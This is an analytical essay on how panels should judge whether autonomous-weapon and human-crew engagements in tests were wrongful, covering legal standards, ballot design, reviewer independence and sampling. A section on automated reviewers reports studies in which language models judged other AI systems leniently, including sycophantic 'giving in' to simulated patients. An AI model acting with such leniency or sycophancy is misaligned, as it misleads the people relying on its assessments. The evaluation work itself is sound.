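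Proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, protects bystanders. As Sari explains, the rule applies only to an attack on a specific military objective, so reviewers consider it only if they accept that the man could reasonably have been taken for a fighter. They would then ask, "If he had been about to fire a rocket, was the expected harm to the people around him excessive compared with the benefit of stopping him?" The answer may depend on whether the system fired a single bullet or an explosive round beside a queue of cars.

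The rules of engagement need their own question because they can be stricter than the law. If the orders at the checkpoint require a shouted warning before any shot, a crew that fires without one breaks an order, even if the shot was lawful. The boundary between law and policy is not always clear. The Pentagon's manual treats measures against cognitive bias as policy that goes beyond the law, but Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision – A Commentary on the Amendments* (2023) argues that the duty to take feasible precautions already requires such measures if they are known to prevent mistakes.

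The ballot should therefore include the question, "Did the shot break a rule of engagement, and if so, which one?" An engagement that broke a rule should count as wrongful, since a commander needs a weapon that follows orders. But the organizers should report these cases separately, because another country, or the same country in another war, would issue different orders.

### Judging on the information available at the time

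The rule against hindsight comes from a questionable acquittal by a US tribunal at Nuremberg in 1948. In late 1944, German forces under Lothar Rendulic had burned homes across northern Norway and forced the inhabitants to leave. Rendulic argued that he had to slow a Soviet advance, which never came. The judges considered the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time" and acquitted him of offenses related to the destruction, deciding that he might have been wrong but had committed no crime.

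Nobuo Hayashi, who co-edited a book on the case, summarizes the book's findings in *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (Articles of War, 2023). Rendulic had thought some destruction necessary, but apparently not the devastation of the whole region. That idea came from the Nazi official who ran occupied Norway, and Hitler approved it. The prosecutors did not press Rendulic on the difference. The judges largely accepted his account without establishing what he knew or could have known about each place at each moment.

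The Rendulic rule nevertheless became settled law, on the condition that a mistaken decision be both honest and objectively reasonable. An attacker who fails to check the accuracy of available information acts unreasonably. Under this "reasonable commander" test, as lawyers call it, the decision must have been reasonable for a commander with the information available at the time.

A panel should apply the rule whether hindsight counts against the shot or in its favor. Reviewers must ignore the fact that the tube turned out to be a tripod, just as a rocket launcher could not have excused a shot fired without evidence. They should also avoid the tribunal's mistake of accepting the decision-maker's account. If the system's log records "weapon, 94%", reviewers still have to check what the recording showed when the software produced that figure.

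Honesty is difficult to apply to software, which has no reason to lie. On the ballot, panelists should judge only whether the decision was reasonable and leave a crew's honesty to its commanders. Time pressure can make a quick decision reasonable for a crew or the system, because it limits what either could have checked. Fear and tiredness should not count, since they would excuse only the crews.

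### Choosing a comparator for a machine

"Information available at the time" is ambiguous when the decision-maker is a machine. Hayashi lists this among the questions that lawyers will have to answer about autonomous weapons. A panel could judge the system against a reasonable commander, a trained operator with the same sensor data, or what the system itself could have sensed if it had looked. The table applies each comparison to four versions of the shot at the man with the tripod, assuming there was time for any check mentioned.

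| Facts of the case | Reasonable commander | Trained operator with the same data | What the system could have sensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera showed a dark bar, and no better information existed | Not wrongful | Not wrongful | Not wrongful |
| The system's thermal camera would have shown three legs, but the software did not use it | Wrongful | Not wrongful | Wrongful |
| The command post knew that surveyors were coming, but nobody told the system | Wrongful | Not wrongful | Not wrongful |
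| The camera clearly showed three legs for four seconds | Wrongful | Wrongful | Wrongful |

The reasonable commander is the legal standard, and military lawyers already know how to apply it. But a commander receives reports, asks questions and knows what is happening elsewhere. Reviewers who imagine a commander in the system's place will blame the system for lacking information about the surveyors, when the person who failed to pass on the message was at fault.

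Heller (2023), in the Harvard National Security Journal, objects to human standards for a different reason. He argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealized soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and feels no harmful emotions, although decades of psychological research show that real soldiers are nothing like this. Heller is right that human crews make mistakes, but that does not justify a lower standard, because "reasonable" describes how soldiers ought to decide. The 2,000 engagements by human crews will show how they actually decide, and a demanding standard is fair as long as it applies to both human crews and autonomous weapons.

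A trained operator with the same data is easier to imagine. Testers could even show the recording to real operators and count how many would fire. But this comparison rewards a system for failing to collect data. If the software never uses its thermal camera, the operator sees only the dark bar and the shot seems reasonable. The operator may also be unable to read some of the data. If a radar return distinguishes a solid tube from three thin legs, the software should have used it, even though a person watching the video could not have seen the difference.

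Asking what the system could have sensed avoids this problem. It also matches Trumbull's account of the law, under which attackers must act reasonably on the information they "have, or reasonably should have". The danger is that reviewers will judge with hindsight. Once they learn that the thermal camera would have shown a tripod, they will think it was careless not to use it. So before they learn what the check would have revealed, they should decide whether it was feasible and worth making.

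This comparison also sets a higher standard for a well-equipped system, even though that might seem unfair to a manufacturer who paid for the extra camera. The law treats armies the same way, because what is feasible for them depends partly on their equipment.

The best solution is to put the last two comparisons in separate questions. For distinction, reviewers should compare the system with a trained operator who has all the data the system collected and an expert to explain any data that people cannot normally read. For precautions, they should ask what else the system could have checked. The unused thermal camera then counts against the system under precautions. The missing message about the surveyors does not count against the system under either question, but someone should still record it.

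### The shot, the order and the scenario

A bad engagement can result from the decision to fire, the human order that set the mission, or the design of the test scenario. The label should cover only the decision to fire, because the failure rate is meant to describe the system or crew. Panelists should record faults in the order or the scenario separately on the ballot.

Sari uses the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and dives onto enemy radars, to show how people and machines divide the work. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defense radars are lawful targets, load a library of their signals and set how close a match must be. In flight, the Harpy detects a signal, compares it with the library and attacks if the match is close enough. If it hits a civilian radar, the order was at fault if someone put the wrong signal in the library, and the system was at fault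 if the library was right but the Harpy misread the signal.

The same engagement can involve both an error by the weapon and a fault in the commander's order. Trumbull imagines a drone that recognizes 99% of enemy armored vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armored vehicle. Commanders could reduce the danger by flying it at night and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools. Suppose a commander who knows the test results instead launches it near a school in the morning, and it hits a bus. A panel should label the engagement wrongful, because a trained operator would have recognized the bus, and should also record the commander's order as a fault.

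Lawyers disagree about how much weight the order should carry. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that people must assess the lawfulness of every possible strike when they activate the weapon. Sari objects that nobody can fully verify a target that the weapon has not yet found, so part of the duty continues after launch. Roff (2022) looks beyond the commander and argues that the officials who acquired an approved weapon should face criminal liability if its violations were objectively foreseeable. A panel does not have to settle these disputes, but its records will be more useful to all sides if it records the order and the shot separately.

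An order should not excuse a shot that no reasonable operator would have taken. If the system had been ordered to treat anyone with a long tube as hostile, firing at someone who was clearly carrying a tripod would still be wrongful. If its sensors showed only a dark bar, the panel might label the engagement not wrongful and record a fault against the order. The final report should give the number of cases with faulty orders beside the failure rate, because a good score will otherwise conceal them.

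The charter also needs a rule for data loaded before the mission, such as the outdated target data reported at Minab. The panel should treat a map that comes with the weapon as part of the system, and a map loaded by the unit's staff as part of the order.

Human supervision complicates the division further. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes revised US guidance under which AI would start actions while people monitor it. If a test includes a monitor who can stop the shot, panelists should record on the ballot whether that person had a realistic chance to do so. A monitor's failure to intervene should not clear the system, because the test is meant to show what the system does.

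Scenario faults need different treatment. For example, the simulator might draw the tripod as a solid tube, or the script might leave the system no acceptable action. Reviewers should then label the engagement unresolved and give the scenario as the reason. The organizers should either exclude every engagement in that scenario from the count, including those by the crews as well as the system, or repair the scenario and run it again.

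Discarding runs for scenario faults only when the system failed would distort the result. Suppose the system has 40 wrongful engagements in 8,000 runs, and its manufacturer persuades the panel to discard 20 of them because of scenario faults. If nobody checks the successful runs for the same faults, the failure rate falls from 0.5% to about 0.25%. Reviewers should therefore check each scenario before they know how the system performed in it.

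### When the system does not fire

A test that counted only bad shots, such as shooting a surveyor, would give an excellent score to a system that never fires, even though that system would let an attacker fire a rocket at the checkpoint. The same test would give an excellent score to a weapon that disengages whenever it detects possible harm to civilians. Sari notes that designers could program a weapon this way, but that doing so would severely limit its usefulness.

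Panels should not label a mistaken failure to fire as wrongful, because the law of war mainly restricts force and seldom requires it. An error rate that combined wrongful shootings with failures to fire would also count killing a surveyor the same as failing to fire on an attacker, and a manufacturer could improve that rate by making the weapon fire more readily.

The ballot can also include a separate question in place of a fourth label, "Did the orders require the system or crew to fire when it did not?", and the organizers can report the answers as a second rate. In the tripod case the answer is no. It would be yes if the tube were clearly a rocket launcher, the man were aiming it at the soldiers, and their orders required the system to defend them. Publishing both rates lets a commander see whether a system avoids bad shots through good judgment or by rarely firing.

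### How sure the panel must be

The charter has to set one threshold for how sure the attacker must have been before firing, and another for how sure the panel must be before it labels the shot wrongful.

Countries differ on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United Kingdom gives a person the benefit of the doubt only when there is "substantial doubt". The United States sets no fixed standard of proof but requires an honest, good-faith belief that rests on more than "mere speculation".

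Schmitt rejects a fixed threshold because he thinks attackers may accept more doubt when the target is more valuable. That may be sensible on a battlefield, but two reviewers could easily value the same target differently, so the charter should specify the mission's threshold and list the circumstances that can change it. The Pentagon's manual offers a reasonable list: the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the attacker is wrong, the risk to friendly forces, and the expected military advantage.

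The usual choices for the panel's own threshold are "more likely than not", "reasonable grounds" and "beyond reasonable doubt". The Pentagon assesses civilian harm using "more likely than not", which means a probability above 50%. UN investigators used "reasonable grounds" for Minab. That phrase has no agreed percentage, but lawyers usually treat it as the lowest of the three standards. The International Criminal Court, for example, needs reasonable grounds to issue an arrest warrant but proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict.

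Suppose a reviewer thinks the dark bar justified a 60% belief that the man had a rocket launcher. That would satisfy Norway's threshold but probably not France's. Suppose also that the charter uses France's threshold and the reviewer is 70% confident that the shot failed to meet it. That is enough to label the shot wrongful if the panel's standard of proof is "more likely than not", but not if it is "beyond reasonable doubt".

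With a lower threshold, a panel incorrectly labels more engagements as wrongful (rate φ) and misses fewer that are wrongful (rate θ). The table uses invented numbers for 8,000 engagements, of which 40 (0.5%) truly breached the standard.

| Panel's standard | Wrongful engagements missed | False wrongful labels | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds | 3 | 22 | 0.74% |
| More likely than not | 8 | 10 | 0.53% |
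| Beyond reasonable doubt | 20 | 1 | 0.26% |

Criminal courts accept many missed offenses to avoid convicting innocent people, who could lose their liberty. It would be strange to give software the same protection, because it has no liberty to lose. Mistakenly labeling an engagement wrongful might delay a weapon or lead to an unnecessary redesign, while missing a wrongful engagement might leave a dangerous fault in place.

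Mistakenly labeling an engagement wrongful can still lead to deaths. If Heller is right that autonomous weapons will eventually obey the law better than soldiers do, rejecting a good one could leave civilians facing a more dangerous human crew. "More likely than not" is a good compromise because it gives mistaken wrongful labels and mistaken clearances equal weight. It also produces the fewest mistakes overall if reviewers judge their own confidence accurately. When such a reviewer is 70% sure that an engagement was wrongful, labeling it wrongful has a 30% chance of being a mistake, while clearing it has a 70% chance.

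A standard of proof that minimizes labeling mistakes can still produce an inaccurate failure rate. If reviewers are 30% sure that each of ten engagements was wrongful, they will clear all ten under that standard, although about three probably were wrongful. Reviewers should therefore record how likely they think it is that each engagement was wrongful, as well as a label. Averaging these probabilities would give the organizers a second estimate of the failure rate, provided the reviewers' confidence is accurate.

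A panel must apply the same standard of proof to the system and the crews. If the panel in the table required proof beyond reasonable doubt for the crews but not for the system, it would report 0.26% for the crews and 0.53% for the system even if they behaved identically. Reviewers may be reluctant to condemn a soldier on a 55% probability, so the charter should forbid commanders from using the labels for discipline.

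### A model ballot

The reviewer receives the orders and the chosen thresholds with the case file, and answers these questions:

1. **Scenario:** Did the test present the scene realistically and leave at least one acceptable course of action? If not, label the engagement unresolved and stop.
2. **Distinction:** If the system or crew fired, could a trained operator with the same data have reasonably believed that the target was lawful?
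3. **Precautions:** Was there another check, or a less harmful option, that was practically possible and that any reasonable operator would have taken?
4. **Proportionality:** If the target could reasonably have seemed lawful, was the expected harm to bystanders excessive compared with the military advantage?
5. **Rules of engagement:** Did the shot break any order in force? Which one?
6. **Label:** Taking the engagement as a whole, is it more likely than not that firing was unreasonable or broke an order? Give a label, a percentage and reasons.
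7. **Human order:** Did the mission order, or information that people failed to provide, contribute to a bad result?
8. **Withheld fire:** If there was no shot, did the orders require one?

If there was no shot, the reviewer skips questions 2 to 6, labels the engagement not wrongful and answers the last two.

The main objection to a ballot like this is that good judgment requires weighing the circumstances together. Schmitt criticizes the idea that attackers check whether they have passed a single threshold of certainty. In his view, trained soldiers weigh many circumstances at once, often by intuition, and reviewers might need to do the same. Suppose the view of the tube was poor but tolerable, the system observed it for slightly less time than it should have, and the bystanders were closer than anyone would like. A reviewer could excuse each weakness separately and still think that nobody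 should have fired.

Voting question by question can also change the result. Suppose one of three reviewers finds a breach of distinction only, another finds a breach of precautions only, and the third finds no breach. Two of the three think the engagement was wrongful, but each question has a majority for "no breach", so a panel that voted on each question separately would clear the engagement.

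Question 6 addresses both problems because the panel counts votes on the label and uses the other answers to explain it. A reviewer who finds no single breach can still label the shot wrongful but must explain why. Reviewers could use this option simply because they dislike autonomous weapons, so the organizers should track how often they use it. If reviewers regularly give the same reason, the ballot is probably missing a question.

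Two reviewers can agree that a shot was wrongful for different reasons, one because the software misread the tube and the other because it never used the thermal camera. Engineers would need to know which fault to fix, and a longer ballot could record that. A single question would be quicker, though, and nobody appears to have tested whether a longer ballot produces better labels for weapons engagements.

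## Choosing the reviewers

The model ballot covers law, soldiers' judgment and the limits of sensors. No single profession is expert in all three, so a panel needs several kinds of specialist, but not all of them should vote.

### What each specialist knows

Military lawyers know what the standard means and how courts have applied it. In the tripod case, a lawyer will separate two questions that other reviewers easily merge: whether the man looked like an attacker, and whether the system should have checked further. But a lawyer who has never worked at a checkpoint may overestimate how much time there was to shout a warning.

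Operators have a better sense of how quickly someone can raise a rocket launcher and what a soldier can make out at dusk. Their knowledge is narrow and goes out of date, so they need recent experience of the kind of engagement they review. A drone pilot would be guessing about a checkpoint, and a veteran who last served at one in 2008 may never have used a modern thermal sight. Clinical endpoint committees also match members to cases. Some add neurologists for suspected strokes, according to *Centralized adjudication of cardiovascular end points in cardiovascular and noncardiovascular pharmacologic trials*, a white paper from the Cardiac Safety Research Consortium, a partnership of academics, companies and regulators.

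Civilian-harm analysts study why strikes hit civilians. An analyst might point out that a man unloading a van at dusk is more likely to be finishing a day's work than starting an attack. Lawyers and operators may know little about how civilians behave, because military intelligence concentrates on the enemy and, as McNerney and colleagues found, has limited resources left for understanding civilians.

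Sensor engineers can establish what the camera recorded, whether the log's timestamps are reliable and what the unused thermal camera would have shown. They should answer these factual questions but not vote, because the panel votes on questions whose answers depend on who is judging, such as whether the system should have waited. Some ballot items require both fact and judgment. For precautions, the engineer explains whether the system had time to use the thermal camera, and the voting members decide whether any reasonable operator would have used it.

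The engineer and the legal adviser should have no vote, and their answers should go to every reviewer in writing. The legal adviser's job is to explain the standard to the people who apply it. Even without a vote, the engineer can decide a case by telling the panel that a check was impossible. The engineer who knows the system best probably works for its manufacturer, so a second engineer from outside the company should check such answers before the reviewers receive them.

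### How experts judge the same attack

In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), De Wijze, Statman and colleagues tested how reliably different groups apply the rule of proportionality. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who study the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. The researchers presented two wartime scenarios and asked them how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

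The academics and officers understood the rule in the abstract, and their answers changed with the relevant facts. The laypeople did worse on this measure. But neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. Among both academics and officers, the level of agreement among Americans differed markedly from that among non-Americans.

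Lawyers' politics may explain some of this kind of disagreement. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, 331 legal experts assessed targeted killings. Their judgments followed the facts of the case but also correlated with their ideology.

*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the De Wijze study, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. That is too pessimistic for a test panel, which does not have to name the highest acceptable number of deaths. Suppose three officers would accept at most 3, 10 and 40 civilian deaths for the same military gain. All three would allow an attack expected to kill one civilian and reject one expected to kill a hundred. They would split only on attacks expected to kill between 4 and 40, and testers can count how many of their scenarios fall in that range. The experiment also covered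 only proportionality, so officers might agree more or less about other questions, such as whether a man with a tube looked like an attacker.

Scholars disagree about whether laypeople should judge attacks at all. In an exchange on Just Security, the legal scholars Blank, Corn and Jensen objected to surveys that ask the public about civilian deaths, arguing that the law depends on the judgment of a reasonable commander and that few respondents understand the information a commander has. The researcher behind the surveys conceded in reply that real decisions depend on context but defended an interest in what laypeople think. Public opinion could reasonably influence how strict the charter is, but it is a poor basis for labeling individual engagements, given how the laypeople in *Unreliable Protection* responded to the facts.

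Adding more reviewers from one profession will not produce a settled answer. Two panels of five lawyers might report different failure rates after reviewing the same files. The same panel should therefore judge both the system and the human crews, because otherwise a difference between their failure rates might come from the reviewers. The organizers should also draw names at random from a list of qualified people, because anyone who picks reviewers by hand can choose those whose views are already known.

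### Independence

Drug companies pay for the trials that determine whether they can sell a product, so medical researchers have had to work out how to keep a committee independent of its sponsor. Under the consortium's white paper, a sponsor may help define events and procedures beforehand, but once the parties sign the charter and reviews begin, the reviewers and the organization that runs the committee should be completely independent of the sponsor. A weapon's manufacturer could similarly comment on a draft charter but have no contact with reviewers afterwards.

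The table adapts the white paper's examples of conflicts to a weapons test.

| Conflict in a drug trial | Equivalent in a weapons test |
|---|---|
| Board membership or significant financial holdings | A job, contract, shares or job offer from the developer or a competitor |
| Taking part in the trial or knowing it intimately | Writing scenarios, running tests or training the crews |
| Another significant role, such as a seat on the trial's safety board | Reviewing the weapon's legality or deciding whether to field it |
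| Expecting to use publication of the committee's work for personal gain | Planning a book or consulting business that depends on the result |

The table includes competitors because a reviewer who owns shares in one would gain from a high failure rate. Scenario writers cannot serve as reviewers because they already know the facts, such as that a tube is really a tripod, and which answer they intended to be right. A lawyer who has already approved the weapon as lawful would, in effect, be checking their own work.

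Reviewers should disclose their interests in writing before appointment and update the disclosure before each batch of cases. The disclosure should include public positions on autonomous weapons, since the white paper also warns against "intellectual" conflicts. Reviewers should be disqualified if they have been paid to campaign for or against the weapon, but not merely for holding an opinion, since that would exclude anyone who has thought about the subject.

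The white paper does not describe how a member withdraws from a single case, so the charter has to. If an operator recognizes a voice on a crew's radio recording, for instance, the operator should tell the coordinator, who brings in a substitute from the same profession without telling the other reviewers why. The coordinator should also be able to require a withdrawal, because people are poor judges of their own bias.

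Reviewers should be independent of the test's managers as well as its sponsor. In *Sugammadex, neostigmine, and postoperative pulmonary complications*, the protocol for a trial of drugs used in anesthesia, the adjudicators decide independently of both the coordinating team and the steering committee. Full independence is less important early in development. Under the white paper, a company may use its own reviewers in early trials if they are separate from the project, and a manufacturer could do the same while it is still fixing the software.

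The white paper shows why disclosure matters. Its lead author was an employee and stockholder of ACI Clinical, which specializes in endpoint committees. Its most striking evidence for using these committees in trials run by non-cardiologists came from the company's unpublished files. In one large trial, almost 50% of the committee's decisions about whether a death was cardiovascular conflicted with those made at the trial site. The figure may be accurate, but readers have good reason to want a second source.

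### Outside members and secrecy

Humanitarian lawyers and officers from allied militaries do not have careers in the force buying the weapon. McNerney and colleagues value nongovernmental organizations partly because they challenge the Pentagon's assumptions, and an outside panel member could do the same before a label becomes final. But case files may reveal a sensor's range or the exact rules of engagement, and few humanitarian lawyers are likely to have the clearance to read the files.

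Medical trials show that reviewers can be bound to confidentiality and still be independent. *Pragmatic trial assessing polygenic risk driven statin therapy for cardiovascular disease prevention*, another trial protocol, bars three independent cardiologists from discussing the trial with anyone outside their committee, including the trial's principal investigator. Independence is harder to protect when reviewers need a security clearance, because the government that wants the weapon also grants the clearance and can withdraw it. The charter should require written reasons whenever a reviewer loses access, and the final report should say how many times this happened.

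Allied officers may be easier to clear, but they bring their own country's view of acceptable harm. The gap between Israeli and American officers' views suggests that a foreign member could change the failure rate even if they are as careful as the other reviewers. An ally on the panel must apply the charter's thresholds, not their own army's.

A better source may be people who left the Pentagon during Hegseth's cuts to civilian-harm staff. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. Those who left include Wes Bryant, the center's former chief of civilian harm assessments. Some may still hold clearances or be able to renew them. Bryant has publicly criticized the department, but opposing its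 staffing decisions does not give him a stake in the weapon being tested.

Outsiders without security clearances can still help by labeling unclassified engagements. The organizers could give the same 50 simulated cases to the panel and to a group of humanitarian lawyers, then publish both sets of labels. If the lawyers labeled 20 shots as failures and the panel labeled 12, readers would learn how much the failure rate depends on who labels the cases.

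### Training and the qualifying round

Reviewers can learn part of another specialist's job. In *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026), researchers asked non-dermatologists to find skin reactions to cancer treatment in medical notes. Before the study began, a specialist taught them the terminology and typical signs, and they practiced on representative cases.

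A weapons panel could divide its training in the same way. An engineer would show the lawyers what a tube looks like on each camera at different distances, and the legal adviser would explain the ballot to the operators. Everyone would then label the same practice engagements separately and discuss their reasons.

The practice cases should include clear breaches, clearly acceptable shots and borderline cases. Feldman, Schurr and Teichman found in *Anchoring Legal Standards* that anchors, reference points people see before making a judgment, can change how both students and experienced lawyers interpret a vague legal standard. If every practice case shows a system firing at children in daylight, the shot at dusk will look mild. For the same reason, nobody should tell reviewers what failure rate the manufacturer expects.

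Reviewers would then take a qualifying round with new cases. It might include ten shots that clearly breached the standard, ten that clearly did not, and ten borderline ones. The people who wrote the charter would agree in advance on the answers to the clear cases, and a reviewer who got more than two of these wrong would take more training and try again with new cases. The borderline cases should test only whether reviewers answer every question and give reasons that fit the evidence. If the organizers rejected people for holding minority views on those cases, the panel would agree because they had removed the people who disagreed.

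Such a round can catch only serious misunderstandings. A reviewer who wrongly labels 1% of acceptable shots as failures has about a 90% chance of making no mistake on ten of them. That error rate is still enough to triple the system's reported failure rate.

The white paper recommends choosing people with several years' experience who can reach a decision even when a file contains only the minimum data the charter requires. That advice suits drug trials, where unresolved cases weaken the result. A weapons panel that followed it could select reviewers who treat a missing recording as proof that nothing went wrong. The practice cases should therefore include a few whose correct label is "unresolved".

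The organizers should replace a reviewer who develops a conflict of interest, discloses a file, repeatedly misses deadlines or keeps contradicting their own earlier labels after further training. They should not replace someone for disagreeing with colleagues. The program office should have no say in the decision. The replacement must pass the same qualifying round as the other reviewers. If a conflict of interest went unnoticed for a time, another reviewer should review the affected cases again.

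A new reviewer may also be stricter or more lenient than the old one. If the panel judged all the system's engagements before the change and all the crews' engagements after it, any difference in strictness would bias the comparison. Mixing the system's and crews' engagements in random order from the start avoids this.

### Automated reviewers

The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center is developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm, according to an unreleased Pentagon report that Turse describes. A test panel could use a similar tool to save reviewing time. The best evidence on how well such tools work comes from medicine, where researchers have compared language models with human endpoint committees.

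In an early study, *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* (Sivarajkumar, Ameri and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 decided whether deaths in Eli Lilly's trials were cardiovascular and matched the experts in only 68% of cases. A second language model gave GPT-4's explanations an average score of 0.98 out of 1 for logical consistency but only 0.31 for getting the timeline right. A reviewer might well have trusted those explanations because they were internally consistent.

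Marti-Castellote, Badrouchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Adjudicate Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Clinical Trials*, got better results with OpenAI's o1-mini, which agreed with a human committee on 86% of deaths, 76% of possible heart attacks and 84% of possible strokes. A separate model rated the confidence of each answer. Among the 69% of deaths with a confident answer, agreement rose to 97%, which implies about 60% agreement for the rest. The researchers suggest sending uncertain cases to people. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*, a review, describes another trial in which a similar arrangement raised accuracy from 83% to 91% and cut manual work by 84%.

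Researchers can also adapt models to narrow tasks. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to extract facts from patients' phone calls, such as whether they had been in the hospital. Its agreement with the reference answers rose from 72.5% to 93.7%, and it outperformed human adjudicators. Vemulapalli, Pena Guerra and colleagues (2026) adapted an algorithm to a new trial using only 20 suspected events of each type. In *LLM and CQL computable phenotypes for myocarditis*, a language model answered a series of yes-or-no questions, and a fixed rule combined its answers. This method classified 23 of 25 patients correctly.

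Several of these studies used outdated models, and newer ones would probably score higher. But agreement that is good enough for a drug trial may still be too low for a weapons test. If a model mislabeled 3% of the system's 8,000 engagements, it would make 240 mistakes, six times the number of truly wrongful engagements.

A more serious danger is that the automated reviewer will make the same mistakes as the tested system. In Marti-Castellote and colleagues' trial, the estimated effect of the drug barely changed when the model replaced the committee, probably because the model's errors had little to do with which drug a patient took. In a weapons test, the reviewer's errors can depend on whether the system or a crew fired. If 20 of the system's 40 wrongful shots happened because its image-recognition software mistook harmless tubes for launchers, a reviewer built on the same software would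 make the same mistake and clear all 20. The system's reported failure rate would fall to 0.25%, while the crews' rate would stay at 0.5% because their mistakes had other causes.

An automated reviewer can repeat the tested system's errors without sharing any software with it, if it reads that system's output. In Shi and colleagues' study, speech-recognition software wrongly transcribed a word as "dead", and the language model that read the transcript reported a death, although the rest of the conversation showed otherwise. An automated reviewer that reads "weapon, 94%" in the system's log could likewise accept that label when other evidence contradicts it.

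*SycoEval-EM* (2026) gives some evidence that models are lenient when they judge other models. Two physicians and a panel of three language models rated 95 conversations between AI systems and simulated emergency patients. The physicians and the models agreed closely on whether the AI had given in to the patient. But the model panel judged that the AI had refused appropriately in 55.8% of conversations, while one physician judged so in 49.5% and the other in 44.2%. The study did not include human doctors' conversations, so the models might have been just as lenient with people.

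Human reviewers can also share mistakes. Operators who had the same training as the crews may find the crews' errors natural, which is one reason operators should not be a majority of the panel.

An automated reviewer should therefore have no vote. It could still search a long file for the relevant order or check whether the radio log and the video give the same time for the shot, but it should not propose a label, and a person must verify any timeline it produces. In the study of skin reactions, one group of reviewers received the model's assessment first and could accept or change it. This saves effort, but Feldman and colleagues' results suggest that a draft label might influence even an experienced lawyer. If the organizers want a label from a model, they should collect it after the reviewers have voted and use disagreements to choose files for a second look.

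### The example panel

For the checkpoint campaign, the example panel has five voting members: two law-of-war lawyers, two operators and one civilian-harm analyst. One lawyer serves in a branch of the military that is not buying the weapon, and the other teaches at a university and holds a clearance. Both operators have commanded checkpoints within the past three years, in units that supplied no crews for the test. The analyst used to assess strikes for the Pentagon. The legal adviser and a sensor engineer from a government laboratory answer questions but do not vote.

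The panel has five reviewers, more than the white paper's minimum of three, though how many votes each engagement needs is a separate question. If three votes decide a label, no profession can condemn or clear a shot alone. Three operators could outvote the other two reviewers whenever a crew's mistake seemed familiar to them. This protection is limited because lawyers and operators from the same military may think alike, so one of the lawyers comes from a university.

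Two analysts and one operator would also satisfy this rule. The argument for two operators is that the ballot repeatedly requires reviewers to judge what a trained operator could have believed or would have done, and a single operator's habits could too easily become the standard. The drawback is that only the analyst's main expertise is civilians. If the analyst withdraws from a case, the panel has no such member, so the organizers need to train a substitute before the first file arrives. With nine people left at the Pentagon's center, the substitute will probably have to come from somewhere else.

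## Selecting engagements and assembling the case file

Reading all 10,000 engagements twice would take each of the example panel's five members about a year of full-time work. The organizers therefore have to decide which engagements the panel sees and what information it receives about each one.

### Three ways to choose cases

The organizers could send the panel every engagement, only the ones the screen flags, or those plus a random sample of the rest.

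If every engagement goes to the panel, no wrongful shot can be missed because of a bad screen. This may suit a campaign of a few hundred runs, but in a large campaign it takes thousands of hours and gives reviewers thousands more chances to condemn a good shot by mistake.

Sending the panel only flagged engagements is the cheapest option, and clinical trials often do the equivalent. A doctor at the local hospital flags patients who may have had an event such as a heart attack, and outside experts review only those cases. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, used formulas and simulations to compare this two-stage method with sending every patient's records to the experts. They found that the two-stage method usually increases bias, and advise against it unless the threshold for referring a case is extremely low.

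A wrongful engagement counts only if the screen passes it on and the panel recognizes it. Suppose the screen misses 20% of wrongful engagements and the panel misses 10% of those it sees. Of 40 wrongful engagements, the screen passes on 32 and the panel catches about 29. Together they miss 28%, while the panel alone would have missed 10%. In general, if the screen's miss rate is θₛ and the panel's is θₚ, the combined rate is θₛ + θₚ − θₛθₚ. This assumes that their errors are independent. If they tend to miss the same engagements, the screen adds fewer misses, because the panel would have missed many of those cases anyway.

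Fewer shots are falsely labeled wrongful, because the screen and the panel must both be wrong about the same shot. Kahan and colleagues show that this benefit outweighs the extra misses only when the local doctor misses almost no events. In one of their simulations, the outside experts make each kind of error 5% of the time and the local doctor wrongly reports 10% of non-events. By their formula, the two-stage method is then better only if the doctor misses fewer than about 4.7% of real events. They also point out that the method is inconsistent, because it relies on the local doctor to decide that nothing happened but not to decide that something did.

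This result applies most directly to the comparison between the system and the crews. Kahan and colleagues use "bias" to mean an error in the difference between two groups, and mislabeling multiplies that difference by 1 − φ − θ. If the crews' true failure rate were 1% and the system's 0.5%, missing 28% of wrongful engagements on both sides would shrink the gap from 0.5 to 0.36 percentage points, even with no false labels. In their simulated trials, 41% to 50% of patients had an event, but wrongful engagements may be so rare that false labels distort a single group's failure rate more than misses do. If so, a screen that keeps thousands of good shots away from the panel is more useful than the formula suggests. The organizers should keep the screen but check the engagements it leaves out.

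The formula also assumes equal error rates in both groups, and a careless screen would make them unequal. Suppose the screen relies on the system's confidence scores, which the crews lack, and catches 90% of the system's wrongful shots but only 60% of the crews'. If both have a true failure rate of 0.5% and the panel makes no mistakes, it will report 0.45% for the system and 0.3% for the crews. The screen should instead use the simulator's record, which exists for both and does not repeat the system's mistakes.

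Kahan and colleagues recommend that local doctors refer every case except those they can definitely rule out. A weapons test has one obvious group to rule out. Under the model ballot, an engagement in which nobody fired cannot be wrongful, and the log can establish whether anyone fired. (The organizers still need to check some of these runs for mistaken failures to fire, which they count separately.)

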